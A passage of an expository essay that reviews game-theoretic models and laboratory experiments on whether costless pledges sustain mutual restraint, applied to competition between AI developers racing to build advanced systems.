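Newer theory addresses a different game, Chicken, in which each player prefers to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Developers might have these preferences if a second racer added a lot of danger. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, finds that public talk can widen the range of possible outcomes in Chicken when players face limits on the messages they can send or understand.

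### A small preference for honesty

Aumann assumes that players don't mind lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and even a slight reluctance to lie can change the theory.

In Demichelis and Weibull's model, players care about honesty only as a tie-breaker, so they tell the truth when lying wouldn't raise their payoff. If both players in Aumann's game pledge restraint and then race, each gets 7. A player who honestly announces that it will race still gets 7 if the other player races, and gets 8 if the other holds back. Honesty doesn't lower this player's payoff, so the player prefers it, and empty pledges can't persist as an equilibrium.

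Once honest racers stop pledging restraint, a small group can use the pledge as a "secret handshake". Its members pledge restraint, hold back when they hear the same pledge, and get 9 with one another. Demichelis and Weibull prove that, if people in a large population play the game over and over, only mutual restraint is stable in the long run. Some players may still lie about other things, but restraint lasts because keeping a believed pledge yields 9 and breaking it yields 8.

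A handful of AI companies making a few large decisions is very different from a population that plays one game repeatedly. The companies may never reach the long run, and one failed experiment with trust could do great harm. The theorem also assumes that the players face a coordination game, so it doesn't apply to a prisoner's dilemma. Nor does a preference for honesty remove every odd equilibrium. Streb and Torrens (2011), in *Meaningful Talk*, point out that if the only restriction is that lying makes speakers worse off, words can still have equilibrium meanings unrelated to their ordinary ones. They therefore also restrict the listener, who must either believe a message's literal meaning or disregard it.

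*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) combines the same slight preference for truth with limited reasoning. The simplest player, at level 0, chooses at random and tells the truth about its choice. Each higher-level player assumes that the other player is one level below it.

When one player speaks in Aumann's game, a level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random, so it races, which has the higher expected payoff at even odds. It thinks its message will make no difference, so it truthfully announces that it will race. A level-1 listener believes whatever it hears and responds accordingly. A level-2 speaker expects such a listener, so it pledges restraint and keeps the pledge for a payoff of 9. A level-2 listener expects the speaker to announce racing, but believes a pledge of restraint if it hears one. Two steps of reasoning on each side are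 therefore enough to produce mutual restraint.

The trust in this model comes from an imagined beginner who tells the truth. That may describe people new to a situation better than executives who have watched a competitor for years. But the model does explain how a pledge can reassure a rival that doubts the developer's judgment. In another of Ellingsen and Östling's games, one player always does better by cooperating. The other can gain 1 by cooperating too, but loses 10 if the first player makes a mistake. Perfectly rational players would not need to talk, but a nervous second player might still want to hear the first say that it will cooperate.

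### When rivals can't see each other's payoffs

So far both players have known the payoffs. Rival developers may not, since each has its own view of the risks and rewards. Baliga and Morris show that this uncertainty can strengthen Aumann's argument.

In their example, two firms decide whether to invest, which here stands for restraint. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 only if both firms invest, so the critical belief is 9/10. Each firm also receives *x* if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. There is a one-in-five chance that the firm that speaks has a cost of 110 and will never invest. Without talk, the listener can be at most 4/5 confident that the speaker will invest, so neither firm invests.

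The speaker may now announce its cost. If *x* is −1, a high-cost speaker prefers that the listener not invest, so it admits that its cost is high. A low-cost speaker can then tell the truth and be believed, and both firms invest. If *x* is +1, a high-cost speaker gains 1 when the listener invests, so it claims to have a low cost. The listener can no longer tell the two apart, so its confidence stays at 4/5 and neither firm invests, even though the higher *x* makes mutual investment more attractive to both.

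They generalise this to any game in which the listener has two choices and the speaker always prefers the same one, whatever its private circumstances and its own plans. If one message made the preferred choice more likely, every speaker would send it, so talk cannot be informative in any equilibrium. Among AI developers, the speaker that never invests corresponds to a company that is in a prisoner's dilemma but looks from outside as if it is in a stag hunt.

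The result assumes that only one side has private information and speaks. *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Morris, 1998) claimed a broader result, but in 2002 Baliga and Morris found a counterexample in which both firms speak. In the counterexample, *x* is 1, and each firm's cost is 10 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/3 and 110 with probability 1/6. Firms with the lowest or highest cost send one message, and firms with the middle cost send another. If the two firms' messages differ, neither invests.

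The middle-cost firms must be at least 90 per cent sure that the other firm will invest before they do. They choose their message because they can be certain the other firm will invest if it sends the same one. The high-cost firms never invest and want the best overall chance that the other firm will. Their message gives them a chance of 1/2, while the other message would give them 1/3. Every firm wants the other to invest, but firms differ in how much they value certainty, which makes their messages informative.

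*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) builds on this idea in a model of two states deciding whether to arm. Each state privately knows its own cost of arming. It most likely prefers that neither arms, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did. Either way, it wants its opponent to stay unarmed, so Aumann's condition holds.

Even a few states determined to arm can start an arms race. Suppose the cost of arming is spread evenly across states between 0 and 100, being unarmed against an armed opponent costs 120, and being the only armed state brings a benefit of 1. The 1 per cent of states with costs below 1 always arm. Because there is now a 1 per cent risk of facing an armed opponent, any state with a cost below about 2.2 arms as well. That raises the risk to 2.2 per cent, so states with costs up to about 3.6 arm too. This continues until every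 state arms.

Talk can stop the spread if both states send a message before choosing. Under the equations in Baliga and Sjöström's model, an equilibrium for these numbers divides the states into three groups:

| Group | Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | Choice after two peaceful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 15.3 | 15% | Peaceful | Arm |
| Fairly tough | 15.3 to 20.5 | 5% | Aggressive | Not applicable |
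| Normal | Above 20.5 | 80% | Peaceful | Stay unarmed |

If both states send aggressive messages, neither arms, because each has shown that it is only fairly tough. If one message is peaceful and the other aggressive, both arm. Fairly tough states accept this because they care most about matching their opponent's choice.

Very tough states still pose as peaceful, so a state that hears a peaceful message has about a one-in-six chance of facing a deceiver. But the fairly tough states have identified themselves, which makes the risk just low enough for a normal state to stay unarmed. The chance that neither state arms rises from zero to about 63 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the benefit of arming alone shrinks towards zero.

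A peaceful message in this model is informative because some states choose not to send it. If customers, employees and governments all expect AI companies to pledge restraint, even a fairly tough company may pledge, and its rivals then can't learn from the pledge how tough it is. The model also assumes that each state's cost is independent of the other's and that determined racers are rare. If most developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, determined racers are common, and Baliga and Sjöström note that talk is useless between two players who are both known to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

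The historical examples include both honest and dishonest peace offers. Britain proposed a pause in warship building for 1913 and meant it, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one, with no intention of respecting the limit.

### A test for any pledge

Aumann's argument applies to pledges that a developer would want its rivals to believe even if it planned to break them. A developer that has secretly decided to race would want this if its payoff is higher when its rivals hold back than when they race. The benefits to an honest developer don't matter. Baliga and Morris credit V. Bhaskar with observing that, in their example, the result depends entirely on what the firm that will never invest stands to gain.

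Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. This statement fails the test if a company that planned to carry on regardless would profit from slower rivals, because that company would also want its competitors to believe the statement and slow down. That isn't evidence that Anthropic was insincere, but its rivals would need another reason to trust it. An announcement that a company will report safety incidents in a particular shared format is more likely to pass, because a company that planned to use a different format would usually gain nothing by persuading its rivals to adopt that one.

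## What two-person experiments found

If Aumann is right, pledges should not change behaviour when a player who races gains from the other's restraint. Farrell and Rabin suspected that pledges would help anyway. Since the early 1990s, economists have tested these views by paying people, many of them students, to play stag hunts with and without a chance to announce their plans first.

Three experiments shaped the debate. Participants chose between neutral labels such as "A" and "B", which correspond to racing and restraint. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a stag hunt in which a racer gains nothing from the other player's restraint, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) repeated that game and added one in which a racer does gain. Charness ran three more stag hunts in which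 a racer gains, along with a prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Critical belief | Does a racer gain if the other holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues; first game of Clark and colleagues | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 4/5 | No |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 700 | 7/8 | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, third game | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 900 | 3/4 | No, a racer loses |
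| Charness, mild loss | 90 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Charness, heavy loss | 90 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 6/7 | Yes |
| Charness, total loss | 90 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 7/8 | Yes |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | 90 | 120 | 10 | 70 | None | Yes |

A footnote in Charness gives the critical belief for the heavy-loss game as 5/6, but the payoffs give 60 / (10 + 60), or 6/7.

### Pledges with no motive to lie

In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, racing earns 800 points whatever the other player does, so a player who plans to race gains nothing by pretending otherwise. Charness reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, pairs that could not send messages never reached mutual restraint. Pairs reached it in 53 per cent of cases when one player could announce a plan (one-way communication), and in 90 per cent when both announced plans at the same time (two-way communication).

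Cooper and colleagues concluded that two-way messages always lead to the better equilibrium in this game and that one-way messages do not. One-way messages still had a large effect, raising mutual restraint from 0 to 53 per cent. But a speaker who pledges restraint gains by keeping the pledge only if the listener also holds back, and with these payoffs the speaker must be at least 80 per cent sure of that. In the first 11 rounds, listeners who heard a pledge held back 82 per cent of the time. Keeping a pledge would therefore earn about 820 points on average, against a certain 800 for racing, and one or two disappointments could easily persuade a speaker to stop trying. Mutual restraint fell from 65 per cent in the early rounds to 53 per cent in the later ones. When both players speak, each hears directly that the other means to hold back, which Ellingsen and Östling describe as reassurance.

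### Adding a motive to lie

Clark and colleagues recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester and sat them at computers, ten at a time in each of two rooms. Each person played ten rounds, one against each person in the other room. A thousand points were worth about 71 pence. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and read each other's answer before choosing. They were told in the instructions that they didn't have to make the choice they had announced.

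With the payoffs from the 1992 experiment, messages raised mutual restraint from 2 to 70 per cent. In the second game, a player who races gets 900 points if the partner shows restraint and 700 if the partner also races. Messages raised mutual restraint in that game only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent.

Players pledged restraint about equally often in the two games, in 85.5 per cent of announcements in the first and 81 per cent in the second. But when both players pledged restraint, both kept the pledge in 137 of 148 cases in the first game and only 32 of 130 in the second.

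Racing was in fact the better reply to a pledge in the second game. Once both players had pledged restraint, each held back with probability 0.496. The expected payoffs were therefore

holding back: 0.496 × 1,000 + 0.504 × 0 = 496

racing: 0.496 × 900 + 0.504 × 700 ≈ 799

Holding back would have been worthwhile only if at least seven in eight partners had kept their word. In the first game, where 96.3 per cent held back after two pledges, holding back was worth 963 points and racing was worth 800.

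In the second game, messages also raised the share of pairs in which one player held back and the other raced, from 27 to 47 per cent. The losses in those pairs cancelled out the gains from the extra mutual restraint. Based on the outcome frequencies, the average payoff was about 649 points a round without messages and 638 with them. In the first game, the average rose from 684 to 886 with messages.

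Clark and colleagues take these results as support for Aumann's explanation, that players discount a pledge that a player planning to race would also make. They did find some effect of talk in the second game, where players held back more often in the last round with messages than without. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time.

The comparison between the two games is flawed because the new payoffs both gave racers a motive to lie and raised the critical belief from 4/5 to 7/8. Someone who was 85 per cent sure of a partner would hold back in the first game and race in the second, even if they thought the partner equally honest in both. A game with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 0 and 400 would separate the two explanations, since it meets Aumann's condition but keeps the critical belief at 4/5.

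### Honest talk that settled on racing

If pledges fail because players have a motive to lie, they should work when that motive is removed. Clark and colleagues tested this in their third game, where a player gets 700 for racing alone and 900 if both race. A player who races wants the other to race too, so a pledge of restraint is both self-committing and self-signalling. They ran one session without messages and one with them. Without messages, half the players held back in the first round, and nobody did after the sixth.

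When players could send messages, they mostly told the truth, but about half the time they announced that they would race. Both players raced in 21 of the 22 cases where both had announced racing, and both held back in 18 of the 25 where both had pledged restraint. If the announcements didn't match, players usually raced. Most pairs therefore ended up at the worse equilibrium.

The payoffs explain why people so readily announced racing. Mutual racing earned players only a tenth less than mutual restraint. After both players pledged restraint, a partner held back 84 per cent of the time, so restraint was worth 840 points on average. A player who pledged restraint but heard the other announce racing could switch to racing and expect more, about 874 points. Averaged over what the partner might announce, announcing racing was worth about 880 points and pledging restraint about 856. Clark and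 colleagues calculate that pledging restraint would have been the better announcement if mutual racing had earned less than about 850 points.

This result doesn't conflict with Lo's proof that talk leads to the better outcome in games of this kind, because the proof covers games in which only one player speaks. When both players speak, a pledge of restraint achieves little unless the other player happens to make one at the same time.

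### Written pledges in Barcelona

In Charness's experiment, only one player in each pair could send a message. The 252 participants, nearly all undergraduates, took part at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with partners drawn at random from groups of six, and the sender was also chosen at random each round. The sender completed the statement "I intend to play" by ticking one of two options on a slip of paper. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998), senders could choose either action regardless of which box they ticked. Mutual restraint paid each player 90 pesetas, or about 60 US cents.

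In the three stag hunts, senders pledged restraint 95 per cent of the time. Pairs reached mutual restraint in 86 per cent of rounds with messages and 16 per cent without, although Aumann had predicted that messages would make no difference.

The size of the loss from holding back alone made little difference. Pairs reached mutual restraint in 84 per cent of rounds with the mild loss, 88 per cent with the heavy loss and 86 per cent with the total loss. People seem to have trusted pledges about equally in all three games, although the critical belief ranges from 2/3 to 7/8.

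In the total-loss game, which uses Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, that trust only just paid off. Senders kept 79 of their 89 pledges of restraint, or 88.8 per cent, slightly above the critical belief of 87.5 per cent. At that rate, a listener could expect 79.9 pesetas from holding back after a pledge and 78.9 from racing. If senders had broken two more pledges, racing would have been the better reply.

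Charness repeated the procedure with a prisoner's dilemma to test whether putting a promise in writing had made people feel bound by it. Senders promised restraint in 71 of 90 rounds (79 per cent) and kept the promise in 7 of those 71. Only 10 per cent of all choices were for restraint, and both players held back in 2 of the 90 rounds. People were quite willing to break a written pledge when they gained by it, and the receivers expected them to.

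The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the matching-clause example before the developers adopted the clause, and the mild-loss stag hunt has the payoffs after they adopted it. Changing *b* from 120 to 80 and *c* from 10 to 50 raised mutual restraint from 2 to 84 per cent, with the same kind of pledge. Changing *b* alone gives the heavy-loss game, where mutual restraint was 88 per cent. Whether a believed pledge was worth keeping mattered a great deal for these students, and when it was worth keeping, a racer's motive to lie did little harm.

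### How a pledge can work even when racers lie

Charness reports counts of who pledged what, so each step of Aumann's reasoning can be checked. He argued that every racer would pledge restraint, which would make *s*, the probability that a racer makes a false pledge, equal to 1. The table gives *s* for each set of sessions, including two that reused the payoffs of the other experiments with one-way written messages.

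| Sessions | Senders who raced | Racers who had pledged restraint (*s*) | Rounds with mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stag hunts, pledge before choice | 30 of 330 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 86% |
| Payoffs of second game by Clark and colleagues | 13 of 120 | 13 of 13 (100%) | 84% |
| Payoffs from Cooper and colleagues | 23 of 120 | 3 of 23 (13%) | 72% |
| Heavy-loss stag hunt, choice before pledge | 95 of 180 | 63 of 95 (66%) | 38% |
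| Prisoner's dilemma | 81 of 90 | 64 of 81 (79%) | 2% |

Payoffs evidently affected whether racers lied about their plans, largely as Aumann predicted. Most of those who raced had falsely pledged to hold back when they stood to gain from the other player's restraint, but only 3 of 23 had done so when they stood to gain nothing from it.

His argument was wrong about how many people would race. In the sessions without messages, 65 per cent of choices were to race, but in the stag hunts where senders could pledge first, only 9 per cent of senders raced. The most telling evidence comes from the rerun of the second Manchester game. All 120 senders pledged restraint, so listeners could not use the pledge to tell which senders would race. Yet 89 per cent of senders kept the pledge, and 92 per cent of listeners held back.

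The pledge must therefore have worked mainly by changing what senders wanted to do. This fits Farrell and Rabin's reply to Aumann, that a sender who expects to be believed does better by keeping the pledge. Their argument applies only if the sender has not yet decided what to do.

Charness also tested this by having senders in the heavy-loss game write down their choice before their message, and listeners knew the order. Mutual restraint fell to 38 per cent, as Farrell's remark about the order of choices and messages would suggest. The pledge could only help the listener guess a choice already made, and it was a poor guide. Of all senders, 47 per cent had chosen restraint. Among those who pledged it, 57 per cent had, well short of the 6/7 a listener needs to expect more from holding back than from racing. After a pledge, holding back was worth about 56 pesetas on average and racing about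 76, though 56 per cent of listeners held back anyway.

Results varied widely between groups around these averages. Of the six groups that chose before pledging, two held back nearly all the time, two soon raced nearly all the time and two remained mixed. In one group, all 60 choices that followed a pledge of restraint were for restraint, while in another only 3 of 46 were. A conservative test that counts each group as one observation finds no significant difference between these sessions and the ones without messages. Less conservative tests suggest that even a late pledge may help a little.

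### Why the results conflict

The difference in payoffs between the Manchester and Barcelona experiments does not explain the gap in their results. In the reruns, which used identical payoffs, one-way written messages produced 84 per cent mutual restraint and two-way computer messages produced 18.5 per cent.

| Messages | Racer gains nothing from the other's restraint (1,000, 800, 0, 800) | Racer gains from the other's restraint (1,000, 900, 0, 700) |
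|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (Cooper and colleagues), 2% (Clark and colleagues) | 5.5% (Clark and colleagues) |
| One-way | 53% (Cooper and colleagues), 72% (Charness) | 84% (Charness) |
| Two-way | 90% (Cooper and colleagues), 70% (Clark and colleagues) | 18.5% (Clark and colleagues) |

Charness suggests three reasons for the conflict: two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one, a written message may be more credible than a message on a screen, and students in different places may hold different beliefs about one another.

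The use of paper slips and of students in Barcelona probably explains only a small part of the difference in results. The rerun of the 1992 game changed both but kept a single speaker, and it produced mutual restraint in 72 per cent of rounds, compared with 65 per cent in the first 11 rounds of the original. That 7-point difference is small next to the gap of more than 65 points between the two versions of the second Manchester game. The effect of paper or place could be larger, though, in a game where racers have a motive to lie.

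A more recent experiment also suggests that using paper is unimportant. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) recruited Americans aged 21 to 65 through the online platform Prolific. They exchanged messages by computer and played 15 rounds with changing partners. In the last five rounds, pairs reached mutual restraint 20 per cent of the time without messages, 90 per cent with one-way messages and 51 per cent with two-way messages. One-way pledges can therefore work very well on a screen and with people other than Spanish undergraduates.

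That leaves the number of speakers as the most promising explanation. In *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (Burton, Loomes and Sefton, 2005), adding a second speaker also reduced mutual restraint, from 52 per cent with one-way messages to 34 per cent with two-way messages, according to figures reported by Ellingsen and Östling. The 1992 experiment remains the exception, with 53 per cent for one-way messages and 90 per cent for two-way messages. Agranov's review chapter, *Communication in Games*, concludes that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts where both players benefit equally, and that two-way messages give less consistent results.

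A second speaker can hurt coordination in two ways. First, the two announcements may not match. In the 2024 experiment, 92 per cent of single speakers pledged restraint, but both players did so in only 62 per cent of two-way exchanges. Players held back only if both had pledged restraint, so mutual restraint could hardly have exceeded 62 per cent. It reached 51 per cent, which means pairs kept roughly four in five of their agreements.

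Mismatched messages explain less of what happened in Manchester. Both players pledged restraint in 65 per cent of exchanges in the second game. Mutual restraint would have been at least 65 per cent if they had kept every agreement, but it was 18.5 per cent. Only about a quarter of the players who pledged restraint and then raced were responding to a partner who had announced racing, compared with three-quarters in the first game. Most of the broken pledges in the second game therefore came after both players had pledged restraint.

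Broken agreements like these are the other kind of damage, and here Aumann's condition probably does matter. When one player speaks, the listener only has to decide whether to follow, and the speaker can expect a pledge to usually succeed. When both speak at once, each has to judge whether the other meant their pledge and whether they believed the one they received. A player who knows that racers have a reason to pledge restraint may doubt both. In the 1992 game, both doubts are less likely because racers have no such reason and players know it. This explanation fits all the results in the table, but nobody designed those experiments to test it, and it relies heavily on a single two-way game from Manchester.

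The higher critical belief may also have contributed. It had no visible effect in Barcelona, where mutual restraint was as common at 7/8 as at 2/3, but senders there kept about nine pledges in ten or more, which was enough for any of the three games. The critical belief has more effect when fewer senders keep their pledges. Each player in Manchester met ten partners. If two of the ten always pledged restraint and then raced, while the rest kept their pledges, a pledge would be 80 per cent reliable, which is just enough for the first game but too little for the second. Players who noticed would start to race as well, making pledges even less reliable.

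Burton and colleagues found that most participants pledged restraint and held back if the other player had pledged it too. A significant minority misrepresented their plans. In some sessions with such players, behaviour converged on an equilibrium where people made false pledges and everyone raced. Aumann described this outcome, though the players reached it through experience rather than by reasoning it out beforehand.

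If a few early lies can decide how a whole session ends, the number of sessions matters more than the number of choices. Clark and colleagues ran their second game with messages in two sessions of 20 people each, with similar results. The Barcelona rerun of that game had 24 people in groups of six. Neither result looks like a fluke, but 84 and 18.5 per cent are averages over a few groups, and other groups might give quite different figures.

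### Reasons, silence and unequal gains

Other experiments have varied what players can say, what it costs to say it and who benefits. In Duffy and Feltovich (2002), *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, mutual restraint paid 70, holding back alone paid 10 and racing paid 55 whatever the other player did. Holding back therefore paid more on average only if the other player was more than 3/4 likely to hold back too (the critical belief). Racers had no motive to lie, because the other player's choice didn't affect their payoff. Ellingsen and Östling report that pairs coordinated on restraint 84 per cent of the time with one-way messages and 61 per cent without any. Talk added less here than in Barcelona because people already held back so often without it, and that starting level varies a great deal between experiments.

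Most of these studies let people announce a plan and nothing else. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that these announcements did no better than silence. When participants could write freely, most gave a reason for choosing restraint, and results improved. The experimenters then expanded the usual menu of ready-made messages to include one with a reason, which worked as well as free writing. A reason is as free to send as a bare pledge, and a liar can copy it, but it may reassure a partner who wonders whether the sender has understood the game.

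Players can sometimes reach mutual restraint without sending a message. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) used the 1992 payoffs and let both players choose whether to send one. When messages were free, players regularly sent them, and restraint became more common. A small charge made messages rare, but pairs reached mutual restraint about as often as when messages were free.

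They explain this by what a paid message would imply. Suppose both players expect to stay silent and race, for 800 points each. If one unexpectedly pays 50 points to pledge restraint, that player must be hoping to end up with more than 800, which only mutual restraint offers. Because either player could break out of mutual racing this way, silence followed by restraint is a stable expectation, but silence followed by racing is not. When a message cost more than the 200 points that mutual restraint adds, nobody could profit from sending one, and players went back to racing.

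The same reasoning fails with the payoffs of the second Manchester game. A player who paid 50 points to make a false pledge and fooled the partner would end up with 850, which is also more than the 700 from mutual racing, so a small charge for speaking would no longer show that the speaker meant to hold back.

Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018), in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, studied one-way messages in eight games that people played only once, so players couldn't learn from earlier rounds how far to trust one another. Senders used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages markedly affected what receivers believed and did, even in games that perfectly rational players could have solved without communicating.

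In all the stag hunts so far, both players gained equally from mutual restraint. Agranov also ran a version that kept the total payoff in each equilibrium the same but gave one player the whole gain from mutual restraint. Pairs then reached mutual restraint only 2 per cent of the time without messages, 27 per cent with one-way messages and 28 per cent with two-way messages. The main obstacle was that senders proposed restraint in fewer than half of their messages. The player who stood to gain from it proposed it less often than the player who didn't, 38 per cent of the time compared with 48 per cent. Broken promises were a smaller problem, since with one-way messages both players followed the message at least 80 per cent of the time.

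## How far the experiments carry over to companies

A pledge from an AI company reaches several rivals at once. They can see part of what the company does, have to guess what it stands to gain, and will be competing with it again next year. Most players in the experiments on pledges faced one stranger, knew both sides' payoffs and risked less than a dollar a round. Some of these differences should make pledges work better between companies than between students, and others worse.

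### Several rivals

A developer with several rivals may have to trust all of them, because a single company that races can take the market or cause the disaster the others were trying to avoid. Suppose each rival keeps its word with probability 0.94, and restraint pays only if all of them do. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them keep their word is 0.94 raised to the number of rivals. The last column shows how reliable each rival would have to be for that probability to reach 7/8, the critical belief in Aumann's game.

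| Rivals | Chance that all hold back, at 0.94 each | Reliability each would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.956 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.967 |

With one or two rivals, the developer should hold back. With three it should race, although each rival is as trustworthy as before.

Real companies probably don't decide independently. They face similar investors, customers and technical surprises, so they may tend to keep or break their pledges together. If they always did, the chance that all hold back would stay at 0.94 regardless of how many companies there were. If instead no two rivals ever broke their pledges at the same time, the chance with three rivals would be 0.82, only slightly lower than if they decided independently.

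The assumption that a single racing rival removes the benefit of restraint matters more. If restraint is still worthwhile when one of three rivals races, the developer needs only two of them to keep their word. The chance of that is about 0.99 if the rivals decide independently.

Economists study the harsher case with minimum-effort games, in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine students choose an effort from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30. If all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. If a player expects the others to choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average than choosing 1 only when the chance that all eight others choose 7 is above 50 per cent. If they choose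 independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to choose 7.

Without messages, about 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round, but in three of the four groups somebody chose 1 and the numbers chosen quickly fell. None of the four groups ended with a majority choosing 7. In eight other groups, all the players announced a number before each round and saw how many had announced each one. Six of these groups ended with a majority choosing 7. With so few groups, the difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, but average earnings over the eight rounds were about $7.60 with messages and $4.40 without.

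Costless talk can evidently help nine people as well as two. However, a majority choosing 7 is a generous definition of success in a game where one low choice cuts everyone's pay. Only one group earned the maximum of $10.40. The messages failed in two groups, and in one of these effort fell to the lowest level. Many players in these two groups announced 7 and then chose a lower number. The least successful group with messages averaged $3.90, less than any group earned without them and less than the $5.60 each player would have earned if all nine had always chosen 1.

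Blume and Ortmann also ran a version in which pay depended on the middle choice in the group, so one low choice did no harm. In seven of the eight groups with messages and two of the eight without, most players ended up choosing the best effort. Messages therefore helped about as many groups in the minimum-effort game, where a single defector could ruin the result, as in this version, which is better than the multiplication above would suggest. One reason may be that a player who chose 1 in the minimum-effort game earned 70 cents whatever the others did, so had nothing to gain by deceiving them. But an AI company that races usually gains from its rivals' restraint.

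### What rivals can see

Rivals can also judge a company by what it did last time. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared past conduct with pledges as a guide to what people would do next. Students in Pittsburgh played several games, each for ten rounds with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced a plan. In others, one player saw what their partner had done with someone else in the previous round. In one of the games, a stag hunt, players had no motive to lie about their plans.

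| | No information | Pledge | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: choices for restraint | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt: signal matched the next choice | – | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: choices for restraint | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: signal matched the next choice | – | 63% | 72% |

In the stag hunt, players' pledges predicted their next choice better than their last choice did. The reverse was true in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who races gains from having its pledge believed. In Chicken, seeing past conduct raised restraint from 54 to 63 per cent, while pledges raised it only to 56 per cent. Since an AI developer that races usually gains from its rivals' restraint, those rivals would do well to give more weight to its record than to its announcements.

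The Pittsburgh players kept about half of their pledges in the prisoner's dilemma, although breaking them paid more. This is surprising because Charness found almost no restraint in that game in Barcelona, even with written pledges. A smaller temptation to race in Pittsburgh may explain some of the difference. Racing against a restrained partner raised a player's payoff from 70 to 80 in Pittsburgh and from 90 to 120 in Barcelona.

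A company's rivals can usually see both what it announces and what it has done before. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, repeated the experiment with receivers who saw both a player's announcement and that player's previous choice. Restraint was no more common than with one signal alone, at 35 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 78 per cent in the stag hunt. However, results depended heavily on whether the two signals agreed. When they did, results were at least as good as with a single signal, and in the stag hunt 96 per cent of senders then did what both signals indicated. When the signals conflicted, results fell to about the level with no information. A company that has recently raced may therefore gain very little from a pledge of restraint until its conduct changes.

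In another version, receivers also saw what the player had announced in the previous round, so they could tell whether that announcement had been a lie. This raised truthful announcements from 56 to 64 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, where players had most reason to lie, but left them at about 90 per cent in the stag hunt.

Promises had much less effect in a trust game reported in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009). The game had 240 participants in London and Exeter, most of them students. One player, the investor, could keep 2 points or give them to a partner, in which case they became 8. The partner then either split the 8 points equally or kept them all. Investing earns more on average than keeping the points if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to split. After five rounds without any information, each group played ten more under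 one of four conditions.

| What the investor learned first | Investors who invested | Partners who then split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| The partner's promise | 41% | 40% |
| The partner's last decision | 63% | 83% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

A promise alone did not change how often partners chose to split rather than keep everything. The rate of splitting roughly doubled when the next investor could see a partner's last decision, because a partner who kept everything would then have to face that investor. In the final round, when no later investor would see the choice, splitting fell back to about the rate without observation. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race is in a similar position, so a good record is a poor guide to what it will do.

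The experimenters also reported players' past decisions without error. Unless embedded evaluators do the same for AI companies, rivals have to rely more on each other's statements, which are least reliable in this kind of game.

### Hidden payoffs

Players in most of these experiments could read each other's payoffs from a table. A developer can't be sure whether its rival is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, reproduced that uncertainty. One player in each pair knew which game they were playing, while the other knew only that one of the two was 70 per cent likely. In some sessions the informed player could announce a plan.

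The experiment had two versions, which used the same prisoner's dilemma (*a* = 4, *b* = 6, *c* = 0, *d* = 2) but different stag hunts. In one stag hunt, *b* was 3, which gives the payoffs of the Royal Swedish Academy's game of war and peace, so a racer gains if the other player holds back. In the other, *b* was 1, so a racer loses if the other player holds back. The table shows how often both players held back.

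| Stag hunt used | More likely game | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer gains from the other's restraint | Stag hunt | 42% | 32% |
| Racer gains from the other's restraint | Prisoner's dilemma | 25% | 16% |
| Racer loses from the other's restraint | Stag hunt | 35% | 85% |
| Racer loses from the other's restraint | Prisoner's dilemma | 6% | 68% |

In the stag hunt, pledges brought no significant benefit where Aumann's condition held, and a very large one where it didn't. But changing *b* also changed how much the uninformed player had to trust the informed player before holding back. Suppose the informed player always races in the prisoner's dilemma, and the uninformed player knows that a stag hunt is 70 per cent likely. The uninformed player must then be at least 95 per cent sure that an informed player in a stag hunt will hold back if *b* is 3, but only 57 per cent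 sure if *b* is 1. McDaniel accepts that the design can't separate the effect of the risk of holding back from the effect of a motive to lie.

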